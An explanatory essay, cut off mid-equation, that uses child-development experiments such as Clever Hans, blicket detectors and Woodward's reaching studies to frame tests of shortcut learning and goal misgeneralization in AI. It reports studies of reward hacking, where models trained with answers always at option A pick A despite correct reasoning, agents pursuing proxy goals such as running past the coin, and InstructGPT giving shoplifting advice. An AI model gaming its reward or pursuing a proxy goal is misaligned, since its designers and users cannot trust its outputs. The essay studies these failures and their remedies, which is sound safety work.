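# Testing whether AI systems learned the intended cause or a correlate, using methods from child development

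## What it means to learn a correlate instead of the intended cause

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples or rewards, and its trainers usually judge it by how well it does on more cases of the same kind. Good results on those cases don't show whether the system responds to what its designers intended or to something else that may have accompanied it throughout training. Developmental psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a young child has worked out what causes an event or has only noticed what tends to go with it. They have built experiments to separate the two, and these can be adapted to test AI systems. The problem is older than machine learning, and its best-known case is that of a horse named Clever Hans.

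### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse in Berlin named Hans that answered questions by tapping its right forefoot. Hans appeared to add, read, count and name musical notes, and von Osten rewarded correct answers with bread or carrots. A commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks that September and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran controlled experiments that autumn and explained the horse's performance in *Clever Hans*.

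In one control, the questioner did not know the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials when Pfungst held up number cards that only the horse could see, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner also knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that no person present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right, then 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each problem knowing the answer. In the other control, Hans wore large blinders. He answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when the questioner was out of view and 89% of 56 when the questioner was in view. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the difference.

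The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, he leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and at the expected tap his head jerked upward by an amount most onlookers never noticed. Hans began tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst found that a questioner could control the tapping even with his back to the horse, so Hans did not need to see his face. Retellings often say that Hans read faces, including the one by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of a 2025 lecture. Her lesson for AI, that evaluators should design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour, does not depend on this detail.

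In AI terms, the number asked for was the intended cause, the feature that the trainer wanted the learner to respond to. The head movement was a correlate, an unintended feature that accompanied the intended cause in training. Von Osten's lessons gave confounded evidence, meaning that the two candidate causes always appeared together, so the evidence could not reveal which one mattered. Because he knew every answer, he jerked his head at the moment the count was right. Pfungst reconstructed the lessons and noted that the wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words kept changing, while the teacher's final movement was the "one constant element".

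A distinguishing trial is a test case on which the intended cause and the correlate predict different behaviour. Pfungst ran his best ones after he had identified the cue. In one, he asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans tapped 20. Arithmetic predicts 13 taps and the head-movement rule predicts 20, while a tired or confused horse would probably produce neither. Trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer are individually weaker evidence, because the head-movement rule predicts only that Hans will usually be wrong, and a distracted horse would be wrong too. To address this, Pfungst alternated them with trials in which the questioner knew the answer.

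### Shortcuts, wrong goals and other failures

Shortcut learning means relying on a correlate that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when location no longer indicated the category. The paper also describes a more serious case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. It did much worse on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data. The reward models that developers use to score a language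 model's answers during training have the same weakness. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the features that lead reward models to favour style over quality.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. The usual example is an agent in the game CoinRun that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe another agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, a bot accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order, so following the bot earned the same reward as visiting the spheres correctly. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it too, still steering capably around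 obstacles, even though it received penalties that it could observe.

By contrast, the same agent showed plain incompetence when the researchers flipped its view of the world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues therefore set two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little extra tuning would bring the ability out, and its behaviour there must fit some other goal. The system need not represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire. A capability control checks that the system could have done the intended task on the test case, so that inability does not explain the failure. Hans would have failed such a check because he could not count under any conditions, so he is a case of shortcut learning but not of goal misgeneralization.

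The reward for visiting spheres was also correct, since the agent earned it only for visiting them in the right order. When a reward is badly written, the agent earns reward for the unwanted behaviour itself. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead paused the game to avoid losing. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that both failures can occur together, since designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from it.

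The distinction between shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization is less clear. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) treat the two as similar, except that the shortcut replaces the rule for acting in shortcut learning and the goal in goal misgeneralization. The consequences can differ more than the definitions. A classifier that has learned a shortcut gives wrong answers, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal pursues it skillfully. For example, the agent that followed the misleading bot scored far below zero, while standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

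### Why high scores do not separate the candidates

At least three rules solve the problem of the stars and moons. A network could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Machine-learning researchers normally test on a random part of their data, which preserves all three correlations, so a perfect score would not show which rule the network had learned.

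Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, deliberately created this situation in language models. They turned mathematical word problems into four-option questions and trained the models with the right answer always at option A. The grader, the program or model that scores a system's output, gave credit for the correct letter and never for a wrong one, but it could not distinguish solving the problem from picking A. On 135 new problems with the positions shuffled, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A about 99% of the time and got roughly 26% right, which is close to chance. The same model got about 67% right after training on shuffled positions.

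Many of these failures were not arithmetic errors, because the model's written reasoning supported the correct answer even though its final choice was wrong. Mishra and colleagues measured how often this happened in two ways. For the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was about 66% of problems when a language model judged the reasoning, and about 19% when a mechanical check looked only at the last number in the reasoning. The two measures differ widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both rates were far lower for the same model after unconfounded training, at about 6% and zero respectively.

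The largest Qwen models in the experiment kept high accuracy after the same confounded training. The data fit both rules equally well, so something about the learner must have determined which one it learned. Researchers call the assumptions built into a system's design and training method its inductive bias. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it handles every part of an image in the same way.

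Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem in general form in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let U be the goal that training rewards and Ũ some other goal. A training environment is ambiguous between them if U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) under every distribution of situations that occurs in training. Suppose the environment is ambiguous, pursuing Ũ leads to very poor results by the standard of U somewhere outside training, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. They prove that the method may then return an agent that pursues Ũ in the new situations, because agents pursuing either goal perform optimally in training. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Its probability depends on the training method's inductive bias, which the theorem does not specify.

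Adding a few distinguishing cases to the training data may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average return by at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of that best average, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the policy of always going to the corner. In their experiments with ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse continued to misgeneralize until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. In a variant where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

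### Associations and causes

Associative learning is learning how strongly events go together, without representing what would happen if someone changed one of them. A well-known model of it, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, is a formula for how these associations strengthen and weaken with experience. Causal learning is learning which events cause which, so that the learner can predict the effects of new actions.

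The difference between a correlate and a cause shows when someone intervenes instead of just watching. A spectator who sees Hans stop tapping can infer that the questioner's head has probably just jerked. If the spectator stops the tapping by grabbing the horse's leg, they learn nothing about the questioner. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(jerk | stop) is high, while P(jerk | do(stop)), the probability of a jerk when someone forces the stop, is no higher than at any other moment. The first probability can be estimated from a record of which events occur together, but the second also requires knowing which event causes the other.

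Pfungst first observed the questioner's head movements and then manipulated them. He and his colleagues used stopwatches to check whether the questioner's head moved before the horse withdrew its foot. The results were poor for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. In one observer's later series, his head moved first in 48% of trials and second in 22%, and the watches showed no difference in the rest. Pfungst removed the doubt by moving his own head at will, which made the horse start and stop accordingly.

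*A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) proposes that young children build "causal maps" of their surroundings. An animal with a spatial map of a maze can take a route it has never walked, and a child with a causal map can similarly bring about an effect through an action they have never tried. Through conditioning, an animal can learn by trial and error that a certain movement brings food, but it can't learn the effect of an action it has not yet performed. Gopnik and colleagues therefore regard new interventions as the hallmark of a causal map, and experimenters often ask children to make something happen instead of asking what they remember.

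### The blicket detector

Such experiments need a causal relation that no child has met before, and evidence that the experimenter can control. The blicket detector, which Gopnik and her collaborators introduced in 2000, provides both. It is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it. A Dutch study that van Schijndel reported in *A developmental psychology perspective on preschool science learning* (2012) used a grey plastic box about 19 centimetres long with an orange top. The child sat across a table and watched whether the box played when blocks or toys were put on it.

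The experimenter held a remote control out of the child's sight. In one setting, any object of at least 50 grams set off the box, and in the other, none did. The experimenter could therefore produce whatever pattern of events a trial needed, and the child couldn't tell from an object's looks whether it would set off the box. No object had any special power over the box, so an answer counted as correct if it followed from what the child had seen.

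The experimenter began by telling the child, "You need to help me figure out which things make the machine go." After each demonstration, she either asked "Can you make the machine go?" and gave the child one try, or asked "Does this one make the machine go?" about each object and had the child answer yes or no. The children also did five practice trials with obvious answers, to check that they understood the task. Van Schijndel excluded eleven children who got fewer than four right, eight of them two-year-olds.

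One trial set association against causation. The experimenter held a toy just above the box and pressed the top with her finger, and the box played music. She did the same with a second toy. Holding a third toy, she brought her finger close without pressing, and nothing happened. A child who has learned the cause should press the top, while a child who has learned only what was present when the music played should reach for one of the first two toys. A child could also copy the whole performance, toy and finger together, which works but doesn't show what the child takes the cause to be. Across all the test trials, the answers of 78 children aged two to five fell into three groups: an older group whose answers fitted causal learning, a younger group whose answers fitted association, and a group that imitated the experimenter.

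### Two questions that are easily confused

A researcher can give an AI system the same test by describing the blocks and the machine in a prompt and asking which blocks are blickets. The result helps show whether the system can infer causes from evidence it is given, but not which feature or goal it learned in its own training. Using a blicket score to measure what it learned in training would lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or disposition its users say it measures.

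A system can be able to infer causes from evidence without relying on the intended cause in its own decisions, and the reverse is also possible. A language model might solve every blicket puzzle and still pick option A on multiple-choice questions, much as the models of Mishra and colleagues worked out the right number and then chose the wrong letter. An image classifier trained on stars and moons of random size and position might classify by shape, as its designers intended, yet be unable to draw conclusions from new evidence. Friedl and colleagues cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to act optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned how causes work there. However, the proof takes the agent's goal as given, and two agents with the same correct causal model can pursue different goals.

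Most experiments on children's causal learning test whether a child can infer causes from the evidence shown. Goal misgeneralization concerns what a system has already learned in training, so a researcher adapting one of these experiments has to treat training itself as the evidence. The training examples replace the blocks, the reward replaces the lights and music, and the system's behaviour on a distinguishing trial after training replaces the child's answer. The experiment with option A has this form, with 1,266 training questions as the demonstration and repeated training runs in place of a group of children. This design requires control over the training data, or at least a good knowledge of them, and outsiders who test a finished commercial model seldom have either.

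The standard for a correct answer also changes. In the trial with the finger and the toys, the child has seen enough to work out what sets the machine off, so a child who reaches for a toy has overlooked evidence. When every training question has the answer A, however, the evidence supports choosing A exactly as well as it supports doing the mathematics. Such a test therefore measures which of two equally supported rules the model prefers. That preference is a mistake only relative to what the designers wanted, which the training data did not show.

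## Separating two features that always appeared together in training

When two rules fit a learner's training equally well, the simplest way to tell which one it adopted is to find two features that always appeared together in training, build a case that separates them, and see which one its behaviour follows. Pfungst did this when he stayed bent forward past the thirteenth tap, and Mishra and colleagues did it when they moved the right answer away from option A. Psychologists use the same procedure with infants who are too young to answer questions, in a standard experiment involving a hand, a ball and a teddy bear.

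### Woodward's reaching study

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward seated infants in front of a small stage with two toys on it. An actor's arm reached in and grasped the same toy in the same place on every trial until the infants lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. These trials confounded the toy with the path, because the hand always reached for the same toy along the same path. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In some test events the hand followed its old path and grasped the other toy, and in others it took a new path to the old toy. Infants tend to look longer at events they find new or unexpected, so their looking times indicate which change mattered more to them.

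Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, even though the hand made the same movement they had been watching. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly. Another group of nine-month-olds, who watched an inanimate object about the size of the arm touch the toy, did not show the pattern. If infants simply remembered which toy something had touched, the object should have had the same effect as the hand.

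A rod differs from an arm in many ways, including how it moves. Guajardo and Woodward (2004), in *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, therefore ran a stricter control with 64 infants aged about 7 and 12 months. Each infant watched a hand reach for a white bear or a coloured ball until looking time over three trials in a row fell below half its starting level, or until 14 trials had passed. The experimenters swapped the toys behind a screen and showed the infant the new arrangement once, without any reach. Six test trials followed, alternating between the two types. Half the infants saw a bare hand and half saw the same hand in a metallic gold glove. These were the average looking times, in seconds:

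| Group | Old path, new toy | New path, old toy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, bare hand | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 7 months, gloved hand | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| 12 months, bare hand | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 12 months, gloved hand | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Woodward's result appeared at both ages with a bare hand but not with a gloved one. The toy and the path coincided perfectly in both conditions, so the difference must come from what the infants took the moving thing to be. In a follow-up, some infants first saw that the gloved hands belonged to a person, and those who watched her closely treated her gloved reaches as directed at the toy.

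The answer also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, 24 infants looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when the agent went to a new goal along the old path and 7.30 seconds when it went to the old goal along a new path. Nineteen of the 24 showed this difference. The paper's subtitle reports a dissociation between looking time and predictive gaze (where infants look before the action is complete). *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), a replication project in two laboratories, found that infants' predictive looks followed the path. Its first study tested 144 twelve-month-olds in five experiments, with both human and animated agents, and none found goal-based predictions. A direct repeat of an influential 2012 study also failed to reproduce the goal-based predictions reported there. It is therefore safer to say that infants react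 to a change of goal than that they predict actions from goals.

Some researchers have proposed that infants connect a reach with the toy instead of the path only if they see the hand pass over one toy to take another, which reveals a preference. They based this on findings that infants form no expectation when the agent had only one object available at first and a second one appears later. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports a counterexample. Nine-month-olds did expect the agent to keep pursuing its earlier object when new ones were present, provided that the action they had seen was an efficient way of reaching it. Seeing a choice between two toys may thus be sufficient evidence of a goal without being necessary.

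### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts Woodward's experiment and several related ones to test machines. Its videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. In its version of Woodward's task, one shape, the agent, moves to the same one of two objects in eight successive videos, with the objects in roughly the same places each time. The objects then swap places. In one test video, the agent goes to the same object as before, which is now in a new place. In the other, it goes to the same place as before, where it now finds the other object.

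A neural network has no looking time, so the researchers used its prediction error instead. Each network predicted the next video frame or the agent's next move, and its largest error during a test video served as the measure of surprise. The network scored a point if this error was larger when the agent switched to the other object than when the agent changed direction. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

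None of the three networks with reported scores passed. Two scored 48.3% and 47.6%, and the other scored 26.3%. The lowest score is the most informative, because a network that had learned nothing would have scored near 50%. This network was more surprised by the new place than by the new object in about three-quarters of the pairs, so it had encoded the goal as a location. The other two predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, a rule that the swap was not designed to detect. A learner that uses a third feature can therefore score near chance on a test designed to separate two others.

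Gandhi and colleagues count the location reading as a failure, although it fits the eight introductory videos about as well as the object reading does. They justify this with the training data, which included 10,000 episodes in which two objects appeared in varied places close to the agent and the agent kept choosing the same object. The networks learned that task but did not generalize from it to longer journeys.

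Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, later showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object, both in a first experiment with 24 sessions and in a preregistered replication with 48, though the statistical evidence was modest each time (p = 0.040 and 0.049). On two related tasks, the infants did not respond as the benchmark's designers had expected. In one, they were no more surprised when a familiar agent abandoned its preferred object than when a newcomer chose the other one. The infants' responses are therefore a useful comparison for the object-or-location question, but they can't be treated as the correct answers for the whole benchmark.

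Researchers have since tried other kinds of models. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) builds assumptions about agents and their goals into a probabilistic model instead of relying on a network to learn them. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* reports that a video transformer, a newer type of neural network, matched the infants more closely than the earlier networks had. However, the paper's analysis of the model's errors gives some reason to doubt that it reached those answers the same way infants do.

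Woodward's study and the benchmark test how an infant or a network interprets another agent's goal, without the observer having to pursue an object. A system could interpret other agents perfectly and still have learned the wrong goal itself. To test for that, a researcher has to separate two features that always appeared together in the system's own training and then observe how it acts.

### Moving the coin

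In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) separated a coin from the end of the level in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent usually went past the coin and ran capably to the end of the level. They report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across ten random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that make training runs differ.

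The coin did have some influence. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such an agent would miss it, and the trained agents missed somewhat less often. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and larger shares helped more. They did not try any share between zero and 2%, so the smallest share that would have worked in CoinRun is unknown.

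An agent that reaches the end of the level could be always moving right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues also separated these two rules by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits a rule of moving right.

The researchers could also check what a second network had learned, because the training method trains two together. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, which guides the actor's learning. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than earlier on, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. With the permeable wall, its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value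 the coin. A researcher who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Cheese, keys and an unhelpful guide

In a maze version of the experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. As the region grew, the mouse gradually did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This was a little surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.

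The correlate can also be a means to the intended goal. In another maze, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

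Shah and colleagues describe a similar agent that earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned nothing. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields were worth collecting. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Its behaviour lay between the intended goal and pursuing shields alone, much as the CoinRun agent was not completely indifferent to coins. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

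The researchers designed those cases to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues found it in a system that other researchers had built for another purpose. This was the agent that followed a bot to coloured spheres in the wrong order. Its training included a secondary task of predicting where the bot was, which did not reward following it. That task may have made the bot a prominent feature, although nobody tested this separately. The original developers suggested training with a wider range of bots, so that following would not always earn a reward.

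Shah and colleagues also produced the effect in a language model without further training. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, a prompt with ten worked dialogues about arithmetic expressions. Each expression contained exactly two unknown variables, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. Two rules fit these examples: ask for whatever is unknown, or always ask something before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied.

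The confounded evidence was in the prompt, so we can infer little from the result about any goal that Gopher learned in training. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, which made the evidence less balanced than the examples alone suggest. Gopher dates from 2021 and is far behind current models, but the design is still easy to reuse. It needs only a prompt in which two rules agree and a question on which they differ.

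Another possible case is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suggest that training had mostly involved innocent questions, for which informative answers were also harmless. But OpenAI had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers. If they did, the model had learned what its feedback rewarded, and the fault lay in the feedback. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

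Each of these demonstrations also relies on a judgement that the agent is pursuing some goal and has not simply broken down. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal criterion. Let τ be the agent's path, R a possible goal and d a device, meaning a fixed rule for acting that aims at nothing. They compare

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) with p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the probability given to each goal or device in advance. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula. In a small grid, an agent that went reliably to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to say which goals should count as likely in advance.

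### Shape, colour and texture

In one of the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places, so location played no part. They then offered the agent a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

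As with option A, training equally supported going to yellow things and going to lines. Langosco and colleagues therefore say that the agent's preference for yellow would be goal misgeneralization only if the designers had wanted it to go to lines. The 89% measures a bias, in the neutral sense of a tendency to resolve an ambiguity in one direction. Woodward's infants also showed a bias, since they saw no evidence that the hand was reaching for the bear rather than for the left side of the stage. Adults share this bias, which is why it seems right to them that the hand was reaching for the bear.

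Psychologists have studied such biases most closely in word learning. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) taught two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a new word for an unfamiliar object, then asked which other objects, differing in shape, size or texture, the word also applied to. All three age groups gave shape the most weight, and the tendency grew stronger with age. In young children it was much weaker when they were asked to group objects that belonged together, without a new word. Landau and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from learning language, not from how children see objects generally. The bias usually helps children because many everyday nouns name things of similar shape, but a single example of a new word gives no reason to favor shape.

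Samuel Ritter, David Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran this experiment on neural networks in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. They showed image-recognition networks a picture of an object together with two others, one of the same shape and the other of the same colour. The networks tended to match the objects by shape. However, the strength of this tendency varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, and it fluctuated during training, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed nearly the same.

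Two years later, Robert Geirhos, Patricia Rubisch and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made images with the shape of one category and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two categories, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it about 22% of the time. The same network chose the shape about 81% of the time after training on images whose textures had been randomly replaced with those of paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category.

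The two findings are compatible because one study tested shape against colour and the other tested shape against texture. A network can prefer shape to colour and still prefer texture to shape. Researchers therefore can't assume that a "shape bias" measured against one feature will hold against another.

The maze agent's preference for yellow has a narrower explanation than a general preference for colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluated them over more than 10 million episodes. They traced the behaviour to agents detecting the goal through one of the red, green and blue channels in which a computer stores an image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and changing only the random seed used in training could change the preference.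 A result from one trained agent may therefore not apply to others trained the same way, which affects how many training runs a test needs.

More recently, Paul Gavrikov, Jovita Lukasik and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in words, in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* They used conflict images, which combine one category's shape with another's texture. By changing only the wording of the prompt, they moved the share of shape answers from 49% to 72%, though no model they tested reached the human figure of 96%. The bias in such a model depends partly on how the question is worded, which a test with a single wording would miss.

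*Vision Language Models are Biased* (An Vo, Khai-Nguyen Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separated what a picture shows from what pictures of that kind nearly always show. For example, the researchers added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo and asked how many stripes there were. Leading models in 2025 averaged about 17% correct on counting questions of this type across seven kinds of picture, and accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background. Unlike the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, this question has a right answer visible in the picture, so a model that answers "three" is making an error, not just resolving an ambiguity. Newer models may do better.

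### A definition of a distinguishing level

Researchers can usually see that moving a coin separates two goals, but intuition is less reliable in complicated environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a definition. Call the intended goal R and the alternative, or proxy, goal R̃. A level θ is one configuration of the environment, such as a particular maze, and V^R(π; θ) is the total reward that policy π can expect there under goal R, with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

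argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ).

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score under the intended goal.

In a small example, the mouse starts on square 3 of a five-square corridor. The proxy goal is to reach square 1, and the intended goal is to reach the cheese. Reaching either goal earns 1 point, once only, multiplied by 0.9 for each move after the first. The game continues afterwards.

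- With the cheese on square 1, both goals call for the same two moves and pay 0.9. The level is non-distinguishing.
- With the cheese on square 5, a mouse that goes to square 1 and stays there is perfect by the proxy and earns nothing by the intended goal, where the best score is 0.9. The level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.
- With the cheese on square 2, every mouse that heads straight for square 1 takes the cheese on its first move and earns the full point. The level is non-distinguishing, even though the cheese has moved.

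The last case shows that moving the intended target isn't always enough to separate it from the proxy. The definition is deliberately one-sided because the concern in training is whether pursuing the proxy ever reduces the agent's reward. With the cheese on square 2, a mouse that stops there is perfect by the intended goal and fails by the proxy, but that doesn't matter here.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Suppose the cheese is on square 1 in 99% of training levels and on square 5 in the other 1%, but always on square 5 after deployment. Then α is 0.01 and β is 1. A mouse that always goes to square 1 and stays there averages 0.891 out of a possible 0.9 in training, and 0 after deployment.

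### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

One possible remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels that maximise regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. In the corridor, the mouse that goes to square 1 has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 0.9 when it is on square 5, so the adversary would always put the cheese on square 5. If the mouse then learned to always go right, the adversary would move the cheese to square 1. Only a mouse that goes to the cheese has zero regret in both levels.

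Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the corresponding objective minimax expected regret, since the agent minimises the regret that the adversary maximises. They prove that any policy within ε of the best solution to this problem also comes within ε of the best possible expected reward after deployment, for any shift within the same set of levels. Nobody has to identify the proxy in advance, because any policy that neglects the intended goal will have high regret in some levels, and the adversary searches for those levels. The proof assumes an ideal adversary and a reward that remains correct in unusual levels.

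The experiments used practical approximations. One samples levels from the ordinary training distribution and replays those with the highest estimated regret. Another also randomly edits such levels to produce similar ones. Both generally reduced the problem. In the mazes with cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. When the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly, the editing method remained robust in all three environments with every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%.

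Such exact calculations are rarely available outside small simulations. Researchers instead use the agent's highest past score in a level, but this estimate failed in the maze with keys and chests. An agent seldom does well by chance in levels with few chests, so its highest past score there was low and its regret appeared small. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

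The methods also need a source of distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained none, replaying levels could not help, and neither could edits that never changed whether a level was distinguishing. Edits that could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one prevented the failure even then.

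## Holding one candidate cause fixed and asking for a new action

When researchers moved the coin or the cheese, they learned which of two features an agent followed, but the agent's training had usually supported both features equally well. Evidence can also favour one candidate over the other, but a learner will miss this unless it compares the right cases. In 2001 Gopnik, Sobel, Schulz and Glymour built such evidence into two blicket tasks, then asked children to act on the machine in a way nobody had shown them. Gopnik and colleagues describe the experiments in their later paper on causal maps.

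### The one-cause and two-cause tasks

The experimenter told three- and four-year-olds that the box was a blicket machine and that blickets make it go. In the one-cause task, block A went on the box alone and the box played. Block B went on alone and nothing happened. Then both blocks went on together twice, and the box played both times. In the two-cause task, the blocks always went on separately. The box played all three times with A, but with B it played only on the second and third tries.

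| | One-cause task | Two-cause task |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| B alone | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| A and B together | 2 of 2 | not shown |
| All trials with A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All trials with B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The bottom two rows show how often the music accompanied each block, and they are identical in the two tasks. A learner who uses only these counts must therefore make the same decision about B in both tasks.

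The children did not, calling B a blicket 41% of the time in the one-cause task and 81.5% of the time in the two-cause task. They called A a blicket 96% and 97% of the time, respectively. Because 41% is high for a block that did nothing by itself, Gopnik and colleagues suspected that some children were simply inclined to say yes. They therefore had 30-month-olds choose which of the two blocks was the blicket. These children picked B 22% of the time in the one-cause task and 53% of the time in the two-cause task.

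Screening off means discounting a candidate cause because it makes no difference once another cause is held fixed. Let A and B stand for the presence of each block and D for the detector playing. A screens off B if

P(B, D | A) = P(B | A) × P(D | A),

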